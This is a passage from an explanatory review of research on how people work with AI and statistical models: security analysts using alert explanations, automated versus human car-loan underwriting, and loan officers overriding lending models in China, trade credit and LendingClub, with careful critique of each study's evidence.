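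*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a likely reason for the results. It reanalysed two experiments in which people judged text with an AI's help. Explanations improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive writing. They did little when people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing people did not already know. A fraud analyst who can see a new address gains little from learning that the model used it too. Explanations have helped in lending, where the evaluators and the task were different.

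### Choosing context for security alerts

If this reason is right, an assistant should help more by finding the facts that matter than by explaining a score. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, built such an assistant for intrusion alerts. Each alert in one of their datasets has 83 measurements, which they grouped into types of context such as packet counts, timing and data size. ContextBuddy learns from past investigations which groups analysts asked for, and suggests the groups most likely to resolve a new alert.

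The researchers had no records from working analysts, so they trained ContextBuddy to imitate simulated analysts. These were programs trained with rewards for classifying alerts correctly and a small penalty for requesting the same context twice.

Thirteen people then used it to sort alerts into six classes, including ordinary traffic, password guessing and network probing. Twelve of them had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person judged four alerts with all the measurements on screen and four with only those ContextBuddy selected. With the selected measurements, accuracy rose from 65.4% (34 of 52 correct) to 86.5% (45 of 52), and mean time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

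ContextBuddy also displayed SHAP values, but these do not seem to explain the gain, because participants reported relying on explanations about equally with and without ContextBuddy's selection. The gain probably came from the information it left out. The fraud analysts had asked for something similar. One wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

The gain is large, but seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one type of alert, harmless traffic that the underlying classifier had mistaken for an attack. Nobody judged those alerts correctly when shown all the measurements, while seven of the 13 participants did when shown only the selection. Beginners facing 83 unfamiliar measurements also have more to gain from a shorter list than professionals who already know where to look.

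ContextBuddy alone classified 75% of the study's alerts correctly, so people using it appear to have done better than either people or ContextBuddy alone. But that figure is nine out of 12 alerts, four of which the participants did not judge in this comparison. The study also had no placebo, such as a random selection of measurements, to test whether people benefited from ContextBuddy's choices or simply from having less to read.

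In a third round, participants could switch between the selection and the full set. Accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and mean time rose to 183 seconds. This round always came last and used different alerts, so tiredness or harder cases may explain the change. Some participants described the two views as conflicting versions of the assistant and were unsure which to believe when the evidence differed.

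### Does the style of explanation matter?

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
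- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats
- a hybrid, with the confidence bar on display and a rationale that participants could open.

| Style | Accuracy | Mean time (seconds) | Mental workload (0–100) | Changed their initial decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
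| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

This seems to contradict the fraud experiments, because a confidence bar is much like a score, and people there did far better with a score and a rationale than with a score alone. One possible reason is that a sentence about a threat list gives the analyst information about the attacker, not only about the model. Using the counterfactuals and the hybrid also took participants some work, which may have made them think harder. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically.

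However, the study had no condition without an explanation and no placebos. It also did not report how often the AI's recommendations were correct, so participants with the hybrid may have done no better than they would have by always following the AI. Each percentage is based on 96 judgements of simulated alerts. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the resulting design advice as preliminary. The results justify testing counterfactuals on working analysts, but it is too early to expect a gain of 17 points.

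### What security practitioners want explained

Interviews suggest why explaining the model may not give analysts what they need. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, managers and developers, and described four types of explanation to them. Fifteen thought highlighted features would help and 14 thought a confidence figure would, while 16 thought similar past cases would help and 16 thought the history of the suspicious file or address would.

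Most of the participants had never used the tools they were judging, and only three had seen highlighted features in a security product. Their approval is weak evidence of a benefit, because analysts in the fraud experiments valued explanations that did not improve their work.

Ten participants wanted explanations so they could check whether the model was working properly, and nine so they could understand the security event. Highlighted features can help with checking the model, for example by showing an administrator that a detector treats all JavaScript as malicious. But an analyst with an open alert is usually trying to understand the event. No participant thought a confidence figure would help with that, although several would use one to decide which alerts to check by hand.

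Participants wanted to know who was attacking, whether the activity fitted a pattern and what to do next. They also wanted examples from their own network, and one suggested using only those from the last 90 to 120 days, when attackers would probably have used similar methods. Participants disagreed about recommended actions. One wanted specific addresses to block but warned that bad advice could make things worse, while another already had approved procedures to follow.

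Ndichu and colleagues describe similar obstacles in their survey of alert screening: explanations fit poorly into existing tools, use terms that do not match the concepts of security work, and can slow down a live investigation. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, by Singh and Mulgund, found that explanations shift mental effort from the alert to the explanation instead of removing it. The fraud analysts who spent extra seconds checking attributions had the same problem.

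Mink and colleagues found that most participants saw the tools' effectiveness, especially their false positives, as a key obstacle to using machine learning. Explanations were not their main concern. "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting," one manager said. Another participant worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm, a mistake the analyst would catch only by investigating anyway.

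## Car loans: automated underwriting against human underwriters

The fraud experiments could not show whether the analysts did better than the model alone. A large American car lender made that comparison for loans by randomly assigning each application to a human underwriter or to software. The software's loans earned more and defaulted less often. Later evidence from the pandemic favours human underwriters, but it is much weaker.

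### From the dealer to the lender

Underwriting means deciding whether to make a loan, how much to lend and at what interest rate. Dealers arrange about 90% of American car loans, according to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025). Once the buyer has chosen a car, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, which compete to make the loan. At a lender that uses both software and people, the software checks the credit report, the applicant's debts and income, and the value of the car. It then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to a human underwriter.

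Software refers applications to a human underwriter when they fall outside the limits for automatic approval or contain details that do not match, such as an address and a Social Security number. The underwriter follows the lender's guidelines but does not see everything behind the software's recommendation. They can call the dealer to check a detail, or approve the loan on condition that the buyer adds a co-signer, pays more up front or picks a cheaper car. They can also use soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into a data field. For example, a past bankruptcy can lower someone's credit score for years after their finances have recovered.

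Lenders vary widely in how much underwriting they automate. Software underwrote 84% of the 4.45 million loans in Khoei's main sample, which covers 2018 to 2022. Capital One and Ford Credit automated almost all of their underwriting, Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters.

### Two million applications, assigned at random

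The lender in the experiment launched its automated system in 2013 and kept its underwriters alongside it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the results. Each application had an equal chance of going to the software or to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealers led to about 140,000 loans, roughly half from each method. The borrowers were risky and paid about 19% interest on average.

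| | People's loans | Software's loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% | 10.2% higher |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% | 6.8% lower |
| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% | 0.44 points higher |

Profit here is the present value of everything the borrower pays, plus whatever the lender recovers after a default, minus what the lender paid for the loan. Most of the loans were still within their original term when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of the profit. But about 19,000 loans had reached the end of their term, and the software's lead on those was 2.5 percentage points, close to its overall lead of 2.7.

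Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. On an $18,000 loan over six years, an extra 0.44 percentage points of interest costs about $4.50 a month, or $325 in total, which is 1.8% of the loan. Higher rates could therefore account for at most about two-thirds of the 2.7-point gain, and probably less, because many borrowers default or repay early. The rest came from better decisions about risk, which is more impressive because higher rates normally attract riskier borrowers and make repayment harder.

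The software put each applicant's details into a simple equation that the lender had fitted to past loans by regression, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. The human underwriters used guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

### Commissions and the 125% limit

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations for the underwriters' weaker results: conflicting incentives, and limits on how much information a person can process.

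The conflict came from how the lender paid its underwriters. They earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed, according to Indarte's (2021) discussion of *Rise of the Machines*. An underwriter earned nothing on a contract if the dealer chose another lender, and a low interest rate made the offer more attractive. But the lender lost money if the rate was too low for the risk.

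The best evidence for this conflict comes from one of the lender's rules. When a risky borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter had to request an exception and charge a higher rate. An underwriter who wanted to win the contract therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers whose loans fell just below the limit. Jansen and colleagues found a cluster of human-approved loans there, with lower interest rates than the software charged. The borrowers also had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than those the software approved just below the limit.

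Among loans between 122.5% and 127.5% of the car's value, those that human underwriters approved just below the limit had a three-year default rate 6.5 percentage points higher than their other loans. The software's loans just below the limit defaulted no more often than its others. The software's profit exceeded the human underwriters' by 7.5 points just below the limit and by 2.3 points elsewhere in the range.

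### Risky and complex loans

The other explanation is that people struggle to combine many facts about a complicated borrower. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how hard it was to predict whether it would default, using a model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The software's profit lead was about 2.8 points on loans of average complexity and grew by about one point for each standard deviation of added complexity.

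The lead was also larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts. The appendix divides borrowers into thirds on each measure and gives the software's lead in percentage points:

| | High debt relative to income | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The paper's abstract describes performance as similar on simple, low-risk loans, but the table suggests the gap was only smaller, since the software still led by 2.6 points among borrowers with high scores and low debts. The software's 5.3-point lead undermines the common argument that human review is most useful for borrowers whose records look bad.

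After accounting for the features of the borrower, car and loan, the interest rates people set also varied slightly more than the software's. This is what one would expect if underwriters weighed the same facts differently from one application to the next.

Indarte points out that the two explanations are hard to separate, because an underwriter may find it easier to bend the rules on a complex loan, and suggests checking whether the clustering below 125% was stronger among complex loans. The answer affects what a lender should do, since a lender can fix bad incentives by changing how it pays people. Some of the apparent human weakness may also come from the guidelines, which give everyone in a tier the same rate, while the equation can distinguish between them.

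Strong evidence shows that incentives distorted decisions near the 125% limit. The evidence that underwriters could not process the information is weaker, because nobody tested how they would do with different pay or better tools.

### What the experiment left out

The experiment compared people with software that replaced them, so it cannot show how well loan officers do when they see a model's advice. Indarte also asked whether software would do worse where soft information matters more, as in loans to small businesses.

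The experiment also did not include a severe economic shock. A credit model's predictions depend on borrowers behaving like similar borrowers in the past. If an industry suddenly closes, its workers' good repayment records may no longer predict whether they can pay next month.

During the 2008 credit crisis, WardsAuto reported that some lenders had switched off automatic approvals after heavy losses. Citizens Auto Finance returned 99% of its approval decisions to people. Its credit manager said applicants were overstating their income or using someone else's good credit. Lenders still let software reject applications, so they limited automation only where a mistake would put their money at risk.

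These were managers' accounts of their own decisions, without a comparison group. The pandemic gave Khoei a chance to test the idea with data.

### How Khoei compared similar borrowers

Lenders usually let software approve the safer applications, so a simple comparison of automated and human underwriting would mix up the effect of automation with differences between borrowers. Khoei avoided this problem by using jumps in automation at particular credit scores.

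At Nissan's finance company, the share of loans underwritten by software jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. Someone who scores 722 is much like someone who scores 718, but is more likely to get an automated decision, so loans just above and below these scores can be used to compare automated with human underwriting.

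1. Take loans to borrowers within 20 points of a cut-off, about 180,000 in all.
2. Check that borrowers just above and just below are otherwise similar. Khoei found no sudden change in their income, in how often lenders verified it, or in how many had a co-signer.
3. Measure how much the default rate changes at the cut-off, after allowing for its gradual fall as scores rise.
4. Divide that change by the jump in automation, because most loans would get the same kind of decision on either side. If automation rises by 10 points and defaults by 0.5 points, the estimated effect on the loans that switch to software is 0.5/0.10, or 5 points.
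5. Compare loans made before the pandemic with loans made after it began.

| Default within | Automated minus human, before the pandemic | Change in that gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 points | +3.6 points |
| 24 months | 0.5 points | +9.1 points |
| 36 months | 1.6 points | +14.3 points |

None of the differences before the pandemic was statistically significant. The later changes were significant at 24 and 36 months, but only marginally at 12 months. When Khoei followed loans made up to three years after the pandemic began, the gap narrowed again. Khoei takes this as a sign that lenders had gradually updated their models, although the data do not show when.

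### How much weight the estimates can bear

An increase of 14.3 points is hard to believe, because only 2.7% of all the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within 36 months. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 5.6 points, adjusted for other factors (step 4). The method therefore multiplies a difference in defaults of about 0.8 points (5.6% of 14.3) by 18. It multiplies any error in that difference too, which helps explain how the estimate could be so large. The 95% range runs from about 2.5 to 26 points, so it is easier to believe that defaults rose than that they rose by 14.3 points.

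The result from before the pandemic is also imprecise, with a range from software being about 11 points better to 15 points worse. Khoei sees the result as consistent with the experiment, where software had less of an advantage among safer borrowers, but the method could not have detected a difference as small as the experiment's 1.6 points.

Other details make it less clear that the models failed. Loans made near the cut-offs before the pandemic defaulted at rates of 3.5% (above) and 4.8% (below), both higher than the 2.7% for the whole period. Loans made after the pandemic began must therefore have defaulted less often, and the result is about how automated loans performed relative to human-approved ones. Automation also became more common near the cut-offs. If Nissan and Volkswagen relaxed their rules for automatic approval, some of the relative increase in defaults could come from that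 decision rather than from outdated models.

The estimate has also changed between drafts. The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* used 13,924 loans and estimated an increase of about 6 points at 36 months. The September version, which Khoei wrote to apply for academic jobs, used more loans and a longer period, and its estimate was more than twice as large.

Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with those that used both software and people. After the pandemic began, the 36-month default rate at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to mixed lenders, with the largest relative rise among borrowers with low credit scores. This comparison covers far more of the market than the one based on cut-offs, and the size of its estimate is more plausible. But the lenders already differed greatly before the pandemic, when 2.2% of loans from fully automated lenders defaulted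 within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at mixed lenders. Mixed lenders therefore had much more room to improve when defaults fell, and Khoei's adjustments for credit score and income may not account for this difference.

### What the underwriters changed

After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger than human-approved ones, in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Khoei concludes that underwriters had become more cautious while the software continued to operate as before. In Khoei's account, the underwriters knew that government aid and payment holidays had inflated credit scores, and they expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries.

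That is a reasonable guess, but the data record only loan terms, not what underwriters were thinking. The estimated changes are again too large to take literally, with automated loans growing by almost 70% relative to human-approved ones. In the July draft, the loan terms had barely changed, and Khoei took this as evidence that lenders had not adjusted.

Interest rates on automated loans also rose by about 3.3 points relative to the others, possibly because lenders wanted compensation for the extra risk. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults. In later work on car loans, the same author found that each extra point of interest raises the default rate by 0.41 points (Najafzadeh Khoei, 2026, *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets*). On that basis, the higher rates would explain only about 1.4 of the 14.3 points.

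### Why lenders could not move more loans to people

If underwriters were coping better, lenders had good reason to send them more applications. Khoei reports that mixed lenders moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people, although in the paper's table this figure seems to be for the fully automated lenders.

Moving even a small share of loans from software to people adds a lot of work for underwriters. People underwrote about 24% of loans at mixed lenders before the pandemic, so taking on another 2.6% of all loans would have increased their work by 11%. Taking on another quarter of all loans would have doubled it. Khoei argues that the existing staff had little spare time, and that new underwriters needed months to learn the lender's policies and get to know its dealers. Lenders that had automated all their underwriting had no human underwriters.

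Updating the models was also slow, because a lender has to wait for borrowers to default before it can learn from the defaults. In Khoei's full sample, 1.2% of loans defaulted within one year and 4.7% within three, so only about a quarter of the three-year defaults appeared in the first year. Khoei adds that major changes to lending rules usually need approval from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, but cites no source for this.

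### Is a standby workforce worth its cost?

A rough calculation can combine the two studies. Suppose a lender makes $100 million of loans a year and has people underwrite a fifth of them, so that it has trained underwriters in a crisis. If those loans earn 2.7 points less, as in the experiment, the lender gives up $540,000 in a normal year. Suppose also that in a crisis year these underwriters prevent 2.6 defaults per 100 loans across the whole business, and that each default costs half the loan. The lender then saves $1.3 million, so it gains overall only if there is at least one crisis year for every two or three normal ones.

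The case for keeping a large reserve of underwriters looks weak for a lender like the one in the experiment. The answer would be different for a lender with safer borrowers, where human underwriters may give up less profit in normal times. The savings are also uncertain because they depend on Khoei's comparison of very different lenders.

Tighter automatic limits would be cheaper than human underwriting. If underwriters protected lenders by making smaller loans relative to the value of the car, a lender could have set its software to do the same within days. Someone would still have to notice that credit scores had become misleading, but they could make that judgement once, for all applications. But a blanket limit also turns away good borrowers whom an underwriter might have identified.

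Faster retraining is less promising at the start of a crisis, because a lender could update its model every night and still have almost no defaults to learn from. The early data might even be misleading, because government aid was helping people repay loans they would otherwise have defaulted on.

Tighter lending limits and retraining would not have solved the 2008 problem of false applications. A lower limit reduces the loss when an applicant invents a salary, but it does not reveal that the salary is false. Somebody has to call the employer or question the dealer to find that out, so a small team that checks facts is easier to justify than a large one that repeats the model's assessment of risk.

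A lender could also keep sending a small random share of applications to people. At 5% of loans, this would cost $135,000 a year in the example. The underwriters would stay in practice, which addresses Bainbridge's concern about fading skills, and the lender could see whether people had started to do better than the software. But the underwriters could not take over in a crisis, because handling even a fifth of the loans would require four times as many people.

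## Letting loan officers override the model

The car-loan experiment compared underwriters with software that replaced them. Many lenders instead show an officer the model's recommendation and let the officer decide. One small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, has tried officers alone, a model alone, and officers who can override the model.

### Why the lender brought people back

From 2016 to 2020, the company's officers judged applicants on their financial records and on soft information, such as a business's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, a model made every decision. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say.

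It did so because of a cap on interest rates. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the model had offset high risks with high rates. When regulators limited those rates, the model refused so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. The cost rule from the first section shows why. Suppose that a lender loses half the loan when a borrower defaults. At 36% interest, it breaks even on a default chance of 36/(36 + 50), or 42%. If a cap lowers the rate to 24%, the break-even chance falls to 24/(24 + 50), or 32%, and the model has to refuse everyone whose chance of default is between 32% and 42%.

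Loan officers cannot charge more than the cap either, so they solve the problem only if they can tell which refused applicants are safer than they appear from their data.

The company's model uses more than 20,000 variables, including the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then meets online with the applicant and the employee who took the application, usually for about 30 minutes, and sets the final terms. The loan is a credit line, which borrowers draw on four times on average.

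### Larger, cheaper and longer loans

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing about 61% of them. Officers also offered far more generous terms than the model suggested.

| Average terms | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
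| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

These officers did much more than catch the model's occasional mistakes. By contrast, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a lending study in which the gains came from correcting a few model errors.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, officers raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount borrowed, and by 0.18% at the median. They raised it on 57% of loans and lowered it on 43%. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's advice. Both figures are before subtracting the officers' pay.

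The December 2025 version gave a less favourable result, with an average effect of about −0.5% and a median of 0.02%. The number of loans and the officers' actual profit were the same in both versions. The main change was the interest rate the authors assumed for applicants the model would have refused. In December they used the rate the model had suggested. In April they used the average rate on loans approved the month before, because borrowers might not accept the model's high rates and the company could have lent the money to someone else. Both choices are defensible, so it is unclear from the data whether officers raised or lowered average profit.

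### Estimating what the model would have earned

The company never made the loans on the model's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the profit those loans would have earned. In one example from their appendix, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan.

The calculation assumes that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much. The company would have earned 3,491 yuan on 50,000 yuan at the model's higher rate. The officer's contribution is then (5,933 − 3,491)/100,000, or 2.4%.

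But the 100,000 yuan the borrower drew was also within the model's limit. If the borrower had drawn the same amount at 15.8%, the company would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would have been −1.0%. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because people with higher limits tend to borrow more. When they applied it to all the loans as a check, most of their other findings weakened.

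Liu, who wrote a formal discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to another assumption, that a borrower who defaulted under the officer's terms would also have defaulted under the model's. A larger or longer loan can itself cause a default, and an officer's generosity does the most damage in these cases. Suppose an officer lends 100,000 yuan to someone the model would have refused, and the company loses 40,000. If the model suggested 50,000, the calculation assigns a loss of about 20,000 to the model's advice. Following that advice would have lost nothing, so the calculation understates the officer's mistake by about half.

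The same assumption hides good overrides. When a borrower repays a loan that the model would have refused, the calculation credits the model with most of the profit, even though the company would not have made that profit if it had followed the model. The paper's results suggest how much this matters. Differences in the loan amount, together with the month, industry and officer, explain about 37% of the variation in officers' contributions. Once the analysis accounts for the amount, rate and term, overriding a refusal makes no measurable difference.

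Chen and colleagues also checked the 15,513 loans that did not default, where the assumption is more plausible, and most of their findings held. But that check leaves out the defaults, which concern Liu. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of default changes with a loan's amount, rate and term, then applying that estimate to the model's loan terms.

A simpler test would use the actual profit on the loans the model would have refused. According to the December version, these loans earned less than those that both the model and the officer approved. They could still have been worth making, since a lender with money to spare gains from any loan that covers its costs, and one with limited funds gains if the loan earns more than the next best use of the money.

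### Applicants who never got a loan

The data also leave out everyone the officers refused. Some of those applicants would have received a loan from the model and repaid it. Officers earned an estimated 1,044 yuan more per loan than the model would have, which is about 9% of the model's average profit. If officers turned away nine such applicants for every 100 loans they approved, and the company had the money to lend to them, the officers' advantage would disappear. If those nine would have defaulted instead, the estimate understates the officers' advantage.

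A lender's records show which of an officer's loans defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. This distorts how managers judge officers, because an officer whose bonus depends only on defaults can do well by refusing almost everyone.

Liu recommends counting the applications that the model approved but officers refused. If they make up less than 5%, Liu would worry little, but a share of 20% to 30% would call for much more caution. The count would not show whether those applicants would have repaid their loans.

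A lender can find that out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it refuses. Suppose the Zhejiang company lent 50,000 yuan for a year at 16% to each of 200 of these applicants, 30% defaulted, and each default cost half the loan. The company would lose 1.5 million yuan on defaults and earn 1.12 million in interest on the other loans, for a net cost of 380,000. Officers approved about 28,000 loans in 2024, so at the average profit per loan, the experiment would cost roughly 0.1% of a year's profit. That is cheap for information that would improve both the model and the officers' evaluations.

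### Family support, home provinces and busy hours

Chen and colleagues also looked at when officers did better or worse. The researchers could observe soft information directly because officers wrote comments explaining their decisions. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help with the interest. Another explained that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff.

The table gives the change in an officer's contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, with each circumstance tested separately.

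| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Comment mentions business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Borrower and officer come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
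| Officer is behind colleagues' usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote region | 13% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the model had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Decision came just before or after a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Decision came during peak hours | 26% | −0.23 |

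The evidence on soft information is the weakest in this table. An officer who wants to lend more than the model recommends has to justify it, so probably writes a longer comment. Because the method assumes that a larger loan doesn't raise the risk of default, it tends to count a larger loan as a contribution. Liu adds that the sample contains only approved loans, so favourable comments may partly reflect officers' choice of applicants, which would exaggerate the benefit.

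The evidence that personal ties and targets do harm is more convincing. Liu expects that the missing refusals, if anything, make those effects look smaller than they are. The effects also resemble what happened at the American car lender, where underwriters charged risky borrowers too little in order to win contracts. In Zhejiang, the company put up a large screen that showed each officer's approvals in real time, and officers who were behind made less profitable decisions.

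The largest effect was for borrowers with other loans, and the December and April versions explain it differently. The December version treats these cases as complex, and also finds that officers did worse in industries they knew less well. The April version treats the same measure as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the model handles such borrowers better and officers should have followed it. The data fit both explanations. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) found that a machine-learning model substantially outperformed loan officers at processing coded facts, which would make a borrower with several debts a poor case for an officer to reassess.

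Fatigue had a small effect. The 12 circumstances, the month, the industry and the officer together explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so a manager could not use these factors to predict which overrides will go wrong.

### A new way to evaluate officers

Before July 2024, the company had no formal system for evaluating loan officers and relied heavily on the number of loans they approved. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on the loans an officer had approved over the previous 12 months.

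| Change in officers' contribution | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Remote region | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind colleagues' pace | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Peak hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

After the change, personal ties did less harm to officers' decisions, as one would hope when favours to people from home start to count against an officer. But falling behind did more harm, perhaps because half of the evaluation still rewarded speed. Peak hours had an effect only after the change. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers were thinking harder about quality, which takes more mental effort and makes fatigue more likely.

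The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. Officers also had more experience by the second half of the year. The analysis dropped loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more long loans from the later period. The drop in the cost of shared origins is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences could have other causes.

### A slider for trade credit

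In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested lender discretion with a randomised experiment. The lenders were trade creditors, which are suppliers that deliver goods and let customers pay later. They used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to assess one by one.

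On 30 November 2018, the platform gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider that started at the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect private knowledge of the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommended number, though they could still depart from it as far as their employers allowed. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with a model's.

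After the release, departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers made many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more overall. They moved credit from the safest customers towards those with lower scores.

Customers of suppliers with the slider nevertheless paid more promptly, and later had better credit scores, than customers of suppliers without it. The improvement came only from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk for public companies or for private firms with a social media account.

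This suggests that people help where they know something that is not yet in the data. Suppliers learn such things by dealing regularly with customers. One customer had written, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys," because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. Suppliers were more likely to have recorded comments about the customers whose limits they changed most.

That advantage may shrink as models collect more information. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025) reports that the share of American banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used AI more also lent significantly more to distant small firms, about which they had less soft information.

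Where suppliers competed for the same customers, discretion made credit risk worse. But later sales orders from those customers also increased more for suppliers with the slider. Suppliers profit from sales as well as prompt payment, while the model predicts only late payment. Accepting a riskier customer to win a sale may therefore be a sensible decision rather than an error. The study did not measure whether the extra sales were worth the extra risk.

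The experiment is stronger evidence than the Chinese study because it gave more discretion to randomly chosen suppliers. But its data end in February 2019, only three months after the release, and one of its two measures of success is a later score from the same platform. Costello served on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

### Checking borrowers at LendingClub

Unlike a trade creditor, who may have known a customer for years, the reviewers at LendingClub, an American platform that arranged loans between individuals, had no history with applicants. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, used the platform's practice of randomly selecting some borrowers for a person to verify, even when no extra check was required.

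In data from 2007 to 2020, borrowers whom a person had verified paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical recorded credit profiles. The increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate, so reviewers seem to have been identifying riskier borrowers.

Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to check whether the higher rates had caused the defaults. They concluded that the increases mainly reflected risk the algorithm had missed. They also allow that reviewers' caution may have played some part, since a reviewer may have more to fear from a default than from charging too much.

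Their further claim that reviewers processed the same information differently is harder to accept. An essay published by Harvard D3, the university's digital research institute, describes LendingClub staff contacting employers to confirm borrowers' jobs. A reviewer who does this has information the algorithm lacked. The essay also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers selected for verification did not get past it because they did not reply or sent too little information. The verified borrowers who received loans had therefore completed the process, and may differ from the rest.

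The result also depends on LendingClub having chosen at random whom to verify among borrowers with matching profiles. If it chose partly on warning signs that are missing from the data, verified borrowers would have higher rates and more defaults even if the reviewers contributed nothing.

### Bankers with seven facts

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people have the final say but no extra information. The study took place at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans and needed advice on which loans to recommend. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans, using seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. It predicted default correctly 73% of the time.

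Twenty-seven bankers then judged ten loans each from the same seven facts. For each loan, they gave a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and could revise their answer. They earned ten euros for each correct answer among two chosen at random, one given before seeing the rating and one after.

The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, however, the result is roughly compatible with anything from an eight-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain. There is no sign that the bankers improved the advice, which is unsurprising because they had no information beyond what the AI had.

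Customers were more willing to follow an AI's advice when they believed a banker was involved. In one experiment, researchers gave 130 bank customers 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they believed it came from a banker working with AI, and 68% when they believed it came from AI alone. Crediting only the banker instead of both made no significant difference, so customers probably weren't swayed by the idea that two advisers are better than one. A follow-up online experiment suggested that emotional trust in the banker explained the effect.

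A banker's presence makes advice more persuasive. This helps customers when the advice is good, and Yang and colleagues estimate that customers ended up better off. But it would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too. Both the AI and the bankers were wrong on three of the ten loans.

### Making the model's decision the default

A lender can also choose how much effort an override takes. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends against borrowers' cars. The company first gave its officers a credit score as advice, and later had an algorithm make the decision, which officers could override.

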